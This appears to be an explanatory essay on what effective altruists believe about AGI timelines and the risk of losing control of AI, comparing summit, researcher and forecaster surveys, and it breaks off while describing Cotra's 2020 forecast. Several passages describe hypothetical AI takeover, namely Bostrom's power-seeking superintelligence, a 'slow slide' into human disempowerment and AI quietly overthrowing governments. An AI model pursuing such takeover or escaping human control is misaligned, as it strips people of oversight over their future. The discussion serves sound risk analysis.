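# What effective altruists believe about how soon superintelligent AI will come and whether humans could control it

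## How effective altruism came to worry about superintelligent AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. It developed in the 2000s around charity researchers and academic philosophers, including Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and got its name in 2011. According to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply its ideas. They pay for malaria nets, campaign against factory farming and prepare for pandemics. Many of them have also come to believe that AI far more capable than people may arrive soon, possibly within years, and that humans might be unable to control it.

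GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities, found that insecticide-treated malaria nets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life. A donor who cares only about the number of lives saved should therefore send the money abroad. Two of the principles in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* lead to that conclusion: scope sensitivity (saving a billion lives matters more than saving ten) and impartiality (giving no extra weight to people who live near the giver in space or time). If a person born in 2300 counts as much as a child with malaria today, then whatever determines whether anyone is alive in 2300 matters a great deal. Effective altruists call the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority "longtermism". The Centre is less confident about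 longtermism than about impartiality.

### How the movement ranks causes

EAs usually compare causes by three factors: scale, neglectedness and solvability (or tractability). 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, defines them so that they multiply together. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do, solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve, and neglectedness depends on how few resources already go to it. Written out:

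good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The units in the middle cancel. The last term explains why EAs like unfashionable causes. An extra million dollars doubles the budget of a field that spends one million a year, but makes no visible difference to global health, on which the world spends about $300 billion.

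AI does well on the first and last terms. *Effective altruism in depth* counts only a few thousand researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems continue to further human values as they become more capable. It counts hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of people working to make the systems more powerful. But 80,000 Hours concedes that neglect is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. If most scientists avoid alignment because they think the danger isn't real, the small number of researchers is only a weak reason to prioritize it.

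80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires foresight. When progress needs new techniques, the score usually depends on judgement. The organisation gives ageing as a cautionary example. Ageing causes almost two thirds of global ill health and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to stop.

The scale scores also contain a large value judgement. 80,000 Hours gives a 1 per cent reduction in the risk of extinction the same score as eliminating extreme poverty. It calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says its yardsticks are not fully up to date. But a reader who accepts that comparison and thinks AI could cause extinction already has most of the case for ranking AI near the top.

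### Why a small chance of extinction can outweigh present suffering

The reasoning uses expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's example, a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving 5 lives for certain, because its expected value is 10 lives (100 × 10%).

At $5,500 a life, a donor with $1 billion could save about 180,000 people by buying bed nets. If spending the same money on preventing some catastrophe lowered the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today in expectation. That is more than four times as many, even without counting future people. Nets would save more lives if the reduction were smaller than about 1 in 44,000. But the 1 in 10,000 is made up. Charity researchers can measure what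 nets do, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars changes the probability of extinction.

Counting future generations makes the numbers far larger. In the classic statement of this argument, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an existential risk as one that threatens the entire future of humanity. He argues that many theories of value imply that even a small reduction in such risk has enormous expected value. He put the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, on assumptions he considered conservative because they leave out space colonisation and minds that run as software. On that estimate, reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth more than a hundred million lives.

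The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that estimates of this kind are inflated, and quotes Bostrom's figure at the head of a series on the subject, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. One of his arguments is that the case for reducing existential risk gets stronger when the risk is lower, as Riley Harris explains in a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*. If humanity has a 20 per cent chance of dying out in every century, it can expect to last about five centuries (1 ÷ 0.2). Surviving the present century then gains only a few centuries of human life, because humanity will probably die out in one of the next few. To get Bostrom's astronomical figures, the danger must be high now and very low for a very long time afterwards. Ord believes in such a future, which he calls "existential security", so much of the disagreement is about whether humanity could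 reach it. Thorstad's argument does not affect the calculation about the eight billion people now alive.

Not all of the movement's leading figures rest their case on tiny probabilities. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later helped to direct very large grants towards AI. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said he was not really sure that a 0.1 per cent chance of living in history's most important century would be enough to justify those grants. His own reason for them was that he thought the chance was really good, mainly because of AI. For people who think as he does, the dispute is much more about evidence than about the philosophy of very large numbers.

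### Good, Bostrom and Ord

The idea of superintelligent AI is much older than effective altruism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines. He wrote that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make (reproduced in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good).

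Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People argued about that condition for the next half century. Good was not a pessimist, though, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. His deduction has a gap, because a machine that can design a better one may do so slowly, or each improvement may be harder than the last.

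Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, turned the proviso into the main subject. In a short essay, Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, argued that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, with muscles and teeth counting for little. His 2014 book of the same title defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and concentrated on a system that plans to seize power in order to pursue its own objective. The book became a bestseller and carried the argument well beyond academic philosophy. EAs often put the point by analogy: people would have as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. (Whether an AI could in fact win such a contest is a separate question from whether it would try.)

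In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, considered AI alongside other dangers and estimated the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) restates his figures for individual risks as 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics (the book specifies engineered ones), and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. For AI, he started from what he took to be the expert view, that there was roughly an even chance of systems able to outperform humans at almost every task arriving within the century. His 1 in 10 therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if they do arrive.

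These estimates are Ord's own judgements, and he asked readers to treat them as orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA found even that range surprisingly precise for such a subject, and suggested that it might be appropriate to remain unsure of the order of magnitude even after a decade of thought.

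By February 2024 Ord saw both reassuring and worrying developments in AI. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not inherently agents that pursue goals, so the scenario he had taken from Bostrom no longer applied directly. They had also been trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong, so the problem had shifted from teaching machines about human values to making them care about those values. But the world's largest companies were racing each other, and he expected people to be able to build powerful agents out of language models, as developers have since done.

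### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most work humans do. Surveys define it in different ways, so a forecast of AGI means little without its definition. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Ord's 2024 talk describes a borderline case: a model trained on human writing that knows more topics than any person and writes faster, but does not exceed the best humans in each area. Such a model is AGI if it can do most human work, but it is not a superintelligence. A chess program that beats the world champion is neither, because it can only play chess.

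An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a plague that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. A worldwide tyranny that could never end would count, even if nobody died when it began.

AI takeover and disempowerment overlap more. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and humans can no longer stop them. Disempowerment is any permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without mass death. Ord's book mentions a "slow slide" in which people hand an ever greater share of power to AI systems. In such a world, each system might faithfully serve the company that runs it, while nobody could any longer halt or redirect the systems as a whole. This would be disempowerment, because humanity has lost control, but not a takeover,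 because no AI has pursued a goal of its own.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. An AI that tries to follow its instructions but makes a disastrous mistake is incompetent rather than misaligned. Misalignment is harder to distinguish from misuse. If a terrorist tricks a chatbot into helping with a pathogen, the chatbot does what its user wants but breaks its developer's rules. This is misuse because the intent to kill is the terrorist's, even though better training might have prevented it.

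Control can thus fail because the AI obeys no one or because it obeys someone who means harm. Progress on one problem need not help with the other. A perfectly obedient AI would not pursue its own agenda, but it would also obey a terrorist or would-be dictator. MichaelA noticed that *The Precipice* focuses on an AI that seizes control but also mentions deliberate misuse, and does not make clear whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes misuse. If the estimate leaves misuse out, Ord's total for AI should be higher.

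### Who belongs to the movement

Some of the organisations that work on these questions are openly part of EA. The Centre for Effective Altruism describes its role, on Giving What We Can's page about the Centre, as "stewarding the movement". According to its *press kit*, the Centre runs conferences, the largest of which drew over 1,500 people in London in June 2025, and has a newsletter with over 60,000 subscribers. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours came together under the Centre in 2011. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) directed readers to 80,000 Hours for how to apply effective altruism to choosing a career.

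It is less clear whether Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, counts as an effective altruist organization. It grew out of GiveWell, and much of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. MacAskill described their foundation, Good Ventures, as committed to effective altruist principles. *Effective altruism in depth* now uses the looser phrase "inspired by effective altruism" for Coefficient Giving, which also funds causes such as housing reform. It funds work on both of the dangers Ord ranked highest, and in 2016 it became the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemic policy.

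The research groups vary as much. Two Oxford institutes that gave the movement many of its ideas, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, no longer exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the web forum LessWrong came out of a neighbouring "rationalist" community that began to converge with the charity researchers in the late 2000s. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with others whom EA had inspired, and people from the movement helped start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sharing the movement's worry about AI does not make the Berkeley centre or the three companies EA organisations.

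The overlap between effective altruism and AI safety may be shrinking. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a member who attended the movement's 2017 conference, reports that AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement, with its own training programmes and many recruits who never came through EA. She also says that people who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50 per cent are a loud minority, even within AI safety. She was defending EA against hostile press, and her evidence comes largely from people she knows.

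## What surveys show effective altruists believe

Numbers can partly check Olvera's remark about a loud minority. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small meeting, the Summit on Existential Security, for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers polled the people who were due to attend, and 59 of them agreed to let their answers appear in public. They are not a cross-section of the movement, but they are close to the centre of its work on AI. (Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the published report, and the organisers then checked its claims by hand.)

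### Dates, dangers and priorities at the summit

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can fully automate more than 90 per cent of the job roles in the 2025 economy. A job counts once someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer has bought them. Under that definition, the median attendee gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all of them fell between 2027 and 2045. Twenty-two per cent gave at least even odds of AGI by 2030, and 73 per cent gave at least even odds by 2035. Forty-eight people also named the year by which they saw a 25 per cent chance of AGI, and their median was 2030.

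This group's answers therefore fit "years away", not "months away". Nobody named a year before 2027 for a 50% chance, and the typical attendee expected to wait about seven years. But these dates are for AI that can do physical work as well as computer work. Several respondents said they gave later dates because of this requirement, and one would have subtracted one to three years for computer jobs alone. The organisers did not ask when superintelligence would arrive.

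They did ask for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. Half of the attendees answered between 14 and 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95. The most common answers were in the twenties, with a second cluster at 50 and above. Nine people (15 per cent) answered 70 or more, which pulled the mean above the median.

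About a quarter of the attendees put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent or more, which supports the "minority" part of Olvera's claim. But she was talking about AI wiping out humanity, while the summit question also covered a loss of control that people survive, and it did not name AI as the cause. The share who think AI will probably kill everyone this century is presumably smaller. Two people who both answered 25 per cent may also have meant very different outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another did not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future after today's humans were gone.

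Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the link was weak. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. This means that differences in expected date go with only about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates (the square of the correlation), so the date someone expects is a poor guide to how worried they are. With 59 people, the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

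The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each problem, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger the movement is best known for, scored −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Asked to pick up to three fields for significant new investment, only 15 per cent of respondents chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and relations between the United States and China were among the most popular choices.

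These answers don't show that attendees have stopped fearing misaligned AI, because the question was about where additional effort should go. Someone could think misalignment is the largest danger but already gets enough effort. Some respondents said they had marked whatever seemed most neglected. The question was also ambiguous about whether total effort was fixed. One reader pointed out that some people seem to have voted for more of everything, while anyone who assumed a fixed budget had to mark something down.

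### The echo-chamber objection

The same reader's more serious complaint was that the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, ask them to read memos by some of the most central people in that circle, then poll them and announce the results as what "leaders and key thinkers" believe. Several widely read memos had called for more work on human takeover with AI, and that topic then came top in the poll. The reader guessed that the circle accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

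One of the organisers accepted that the meeting selects for a certain outlook and thought this fair for an event about existential risk. He disputed the influence of the memos. Soon after the memo platform opened, attendees' votes began to determine which memos people saw first, and attendees voted heavily for those about the risks of obedient AI. He also thought many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though he lacked complete data.

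His reply weakens the charge that the organisers steered the answers, but it doesn't address selection bias among the attendees. If they voted for those memos of their own accord, they probably arrived already inclined to agree with them. The disputed memos were about priorities, so the complaint has little bearing on the median of 2033 or the 25 per cent.

Selection probably affects those figures too. People who think AGI is a century off rarely choose careers in AI safety, and people who worry mainly about the harm AI does now tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would probably not attend a summit on existential security. Another reader listed five groups who think differently from the summit's core: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study AI as a social and political problem, and Anthropic staff. An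 attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. More pause campaigners would probably have raised the risk figures, and more academics would probably have lowered them.

### What ordinary members say

The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveys the wider movement. About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 round. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report that AI risks tied with global health and poverty for first place, with roughly 70 per cent of respondents calling each a top or near-top priority. Thirty-five per cent made AI a top priority, and 30 per cent did so for global health. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes global health and poverty as dominant in the first surveys, which began in 2015.

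More engaged effective altruists tend to be more concerned about AI. Members who considered themselves highly engaged would give 38.9 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to helping people alive now. Less engaged members would give 29.7 per cent to longtermist causes and 45.8 per cent to people alive now. Engagement predicted priorities better than age, sex or any other trait that Pedersen and Moss examined. So leaders and ordinary members differ, at least in emphasis.

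No such comparison is possible for dates and probabilities, because these questions covered only priorities. A member may put AI first because she expects AGI by 2030, or because she gives disaster a small chance but, like Bostrom, multiplies that chance by the vast number of future lives at stake. One reader of the results thought that many EAs fear disaster from AI within ten years and would do so even if they gave no weight to future generations. The reply was that members who rate AI highly allot almost twice as much to longtermist causes and tend to agree that the very long-term future matters most. This isn't conclusive, because the survey's longtermist category explicitly included global catastrophic risks, and a member who feared only for people alive today could have chosen it too.

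### Researchers and forecasters outside the movement

Two regular polls show how far this outlook differs from that of other informed people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016 and is led by Katja Grace. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI venues. About 10 per cent replied, in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, so the answers are old for a field that moves this fast.

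The other poll is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the spring 2026 round, which included a question about AGI. The table shows each group's median date for a 50 per cent chance, next to what the group was asked to imagine.

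| Who answered, and when | What had to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Machines could do over 90 per cent of 2025 job roles better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | For any occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
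| Panel's AI experts, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | As for the panel's experts | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel gave its dates on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, which makes AGI seem closer than the panel expects. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. An expert who gives that 80 per cent chance, and who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century, is giving it a 40 per cent chance by 2050 overall (80% × 50%).

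### How much of the gap in dates is wording

AI Impacts calls the ability to do every task "high-level machine intelligence" and the ability to do every occupation "full automation of labour". Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the researchers put full automation 56 years later, even though the same kind of people answered both questions. According to Portfolio, the survey team is unsure why, though the different definitions and phrasings may be part of the reason.

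This makes the nine-year gap between the summit and the task question less informative than it looks. The summit's definition is about jobs and is worded much like the occupations question, and the gap between those two is 65 years. But the organisers asked about 90 per cent of jobs instead of all of them, and the last tenth may be much the hardest to automate. The summit's answers were also much closer together. The middle half of them covered five years, whereas in the 2023 round of the researchers' survey, half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. One reader of the summit results thought the looser definition could explain most of the difference, including the narrower spread. Another thought the difference was mostly due to who was surveyed.

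Both could be right. If researchers disagree mainly about the last few occupations, leaving those out would make their answers earlier and closer together. To separate the two effects, someone would have to ask the researchers the summit's question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a better test, because its members answered within a few months of the summit. Their definition leaves out jobs that are mainly physical, which summit attendees gave as the reason for their later dates. That should have made the panel's date earlier, as should the experts' assumption that AGI comes this century, yet their median is still 17 years later than the summit's. Their definition is stricter in one respect, since the AI must beat a very good professional in every occupation it covers. The wording may therefore still explain some of the gap, but it would be hard to attribute all of it to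 that.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the EA Forum, criticised how the Forecasting Research Institute reported its expert panel's answers to a question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios, but it reported their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. An expert who expects 23 per cent of colleagues to pick a scenario has not said that it has a 23 per cent chance of happening. The institute corrected its report after the criticism.

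AI researchers aren't a uniform group either. According to Portfolio's article, the survey team warned that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which the team drew its list. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff. A sample with more company staff might therefore have given earlier dates. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

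A later poll that used an easier definition of AGI produced much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, covers this poll of 103 published AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Twenty-two per cent thought AGI already existed, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. The sample is small, and half of the respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Depending on the poll and definition it used, a newspaper could truthfully report that most AI researchers expect AGI by about 2031 or that they expect it in 2098.

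### How much of the gap in risk is people

Wording seems to matter less for estimates of the chance of disaster. The AI Impacts survey asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for December 2024. The pooled mean for three versions of the question was 18.2 per cent. Fifty-one per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

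The median had been 5 per cent a year earlier, but its doubling overstates how much opinion changed. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, had already given at least 10 per cent. A small shift in answers could therefore move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

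The summit's median of 25 per cent is two and a half times the researchers' figure, and its mean of 34 per cent is almost twice theirs. The questions differed slightly. Summit attendees could count nuclear war or a pandemic, which would raise their answers, but only up to 2100, which would lower them. Since rewording the question changed the researchers' answers so little, most of the gap probably comes from differences between the two groups.

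A survey of an audience at Harvard provides some evidence for this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience's question also included the word "unimpeded" in brackets, and they chose from bands instead of writing a number and answered more than two years later. Those differences probably do not explain a tenfold gap. Much of it probably reflects who chose to attend, since people who go to an event about extinction are unusual, as are people who accept an invitation to a summit about it.

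The forecasting panel is less worried still. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the Forecasting Research Institute's round from May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent. The experts were less worried than the summit attendees even when assuming rapid progress, which most attendees do not expect.

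How much the summit and the panel disagree, however, depends on which outcomes make up the summit's 25 per cent. If it is mostly extinction, they disagree greatly, because extinction is far worse than the deaths of one person in ten and should be less likely. If it is mostly a future in which people survive without control, the panel's question does not cover that outcome, and the two groups may disagree less than they appear to.

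The same probability can also refer to very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards. In that report, catastrophic harm means at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The median AI researcher's 10 per cent is the chance that humanity ends or loses control over its own future.

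In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of AI researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Around 70 per cent said the same of dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Only 46 per cent said it of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3 per cent, asked an open question, named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can think AI has a one in ten chance of ending humanity's control over its future and still worry more about something else. Many effective altruists would find this baffling, since they rank causes by expected loss.

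### Friends, funders and the origin of the belief

Members of the movement learn about AI from one another, often work together and draw on the same funders, so good and bad arguments alike could spread quickly among them. The link between engagement and concern about AI is consistent with either possibility. Committed members may have studied the arguments for longer, or people who doubt the arguments may drift away. Pedersen and Moss also found that members who give AI a high priority are more likely to reject the idea that EAs should defer to mainstream experts, so a poll of those experts is unlikely to change their minds.

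Social pressure can affect survey answers. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reports an older poll, discusses whether respondents leaned towards its author's well-known pessimism or reacted to his job at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A small Swedish poll raises a similar question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. The most pessimistic answers, between 60 and 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors at the same university. Three answers prove little, but one would expect this pattern if colleagues persuade each other.

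Coefficient Giving has also made grants to the pollsters AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's policy experts include people from GovAI, a research centre that began inside the Future of Humanity Institute. If these ties had biased the panel's results, one would expect them to resemble the summit's, but the panel's median date for AGI is much later and its estimates of the chance of catastrophe are lower.

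Low response rates could also bias the results, because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which presents the 2023 round, one participant doubted that everyone in such a broad group could be an expert. Another replied that a response rate of 15 per cent did not seriously undermine the conclusions, and that "expert" had always meant an expert in machine learning. The respondents' knowledge of how AI systems work is relevant, but very few had thought at length about the long-term effects that the survey asked about.

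Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now one of longtermism's harshest critics, places it and effective altruism in a family of techno-utopian ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Torres argues that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. On this view, the surveys measure how far an ideology has spread among people with money and influence.

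The usual reply is that a belief can be true regardless of how people came to hold it. An epidemiologist who first learned to fear pandemics from her friends may still be right about them. Torres's history might explain why so many people at one summit agree, but it cannot show that AGI is far off or that people could control it. But if friendship and selection explain much of the agreement, then 59 people agreeing is far weaker evidence for effective altruists' views than 59 people reaching the same view separately.

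Torres also makes a simpler objection, which applies to everyone in the table, that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, which quotes Torres, refers to research from 2012 in which experts predicted the long-term future of AI no better than the public did. Superforecasters have better credentials, but they earned them mostly on political questions that were soon settled. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 33 of them gave AGI only a 25 per cent chance by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, under a definition that a system could meet without being able to do most remote jobs. If expert polls are poor guides to the future of AI, critics of effective altruism cannot rely on the researchers' 2098 any more than effective altruists can rely on 2033.

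## What "months or years away" means, and how the forecasts have moved

The summit attendees gave 2033 as their median date for machines that can do nearly every job, including physical work. People who now speak of months usually mean an earlier event, when AI takes over the research that improves AI. They think this may happen soon and that systems far beyond human ability would quickly follow. Some of the gap between "months" and "years" therefore comes from people dating different events. More of it comes from the kind of date they give, since a newspaper can report a most likely year, a median or a 10 per cent chance as "the prediction".

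### Which event the date is for

Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. That is a higher bar, because research requires coding and also deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls "research taste".

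A company could pass either test and still keep all its staff, because the tests compare people working without AI to AI working alone, and a team of both may well do better than either.

The group's next milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Its lead over the experts can be narrow, whereas superintelligence requires a wide one.

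People also disagree about how much time separates these milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in his AI newsletter, expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to the other milestones, because a company could use it to build better AIs. This is Good's deduction again, and it has the same gap, because each improvement may be harder than the last. The podcast host Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports the views of Ege Erdil, a researcher who is more sceptical than Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. A journalist could accurately report that he thinks such AIs might be two years away, or that he thinks automation will take until 2040.

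Mowshowitz also lists events that happen outside the laboratory: a visible effect on the physical world, a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, an open takeover by AI, and everyone's death. A forecast of one doesn't apply to the others, because an AI that could overthrow a government might never try, and elections might continue for years after AI had quietly made the government irrelevant.

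### What kind of date it is

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single most likely year. AI forecasts usually have a long tail because progress could stall for decades, and this makes the median later than the mode.

A forecast can put the most likely arrival within a few years and still leave some chance of a much longer wait. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by June 2027, a 50 per cent chance by January 2030 and a 90 per cent chance by October 2070. His forecast meant that an automated coder might arrive within a year but might also take more than four decades.

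People also tend to hear a short timeline as a prediction about next year. Suppose that someone in early 2026 gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which is about what the typical summit attendee thought. If *p* is the chance in any one year, given that AGI has not yet arrived, and it stays the same for all five years, then

(1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> = 0.75, so *p* ≈ 5.6%

The typical attendee gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. The first forecast averages about 5.6 per cent a year, which implies about 94 per cent confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next twelve months. To reach 50 per cent by 2033, the yearly chance has to rise to about 12.6 per cent after 2030. Someone who believes both forecasts should therefore put the early years below the average, so 5.6 per cent is probably too high for the first year.

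Someone who gives a 1 in 3 chance within a year, assuming a constant rate, reaches even odds only after about 20 months. That person has good reason to be alarmed, but still thinks it probably won't happen within the year.

The forecasts also depend on conditions. Lifland and his colleagues made their August forecasts on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and their November ones on the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown. A forecaster might give a milestone a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and also see a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would rule out 2027. Her overall probability would then be 42 per cent (70% × 60%), so she could say "likely in 2027" with the condition and "probably not in 2027" without it. The condition matters a great deal here because Lifland and his colleagues want companies to pause or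 slow down, and so are trying to prevent the future their dates describe.

### From 2050 to 2027

The forecast that shaped the movement's thinking in the early 2020s gave a much later date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution) by comparing it with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, or all the computation brains did over the course of evolution. She then estimated when better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make that training feasible. Her median estimate was about 2050.

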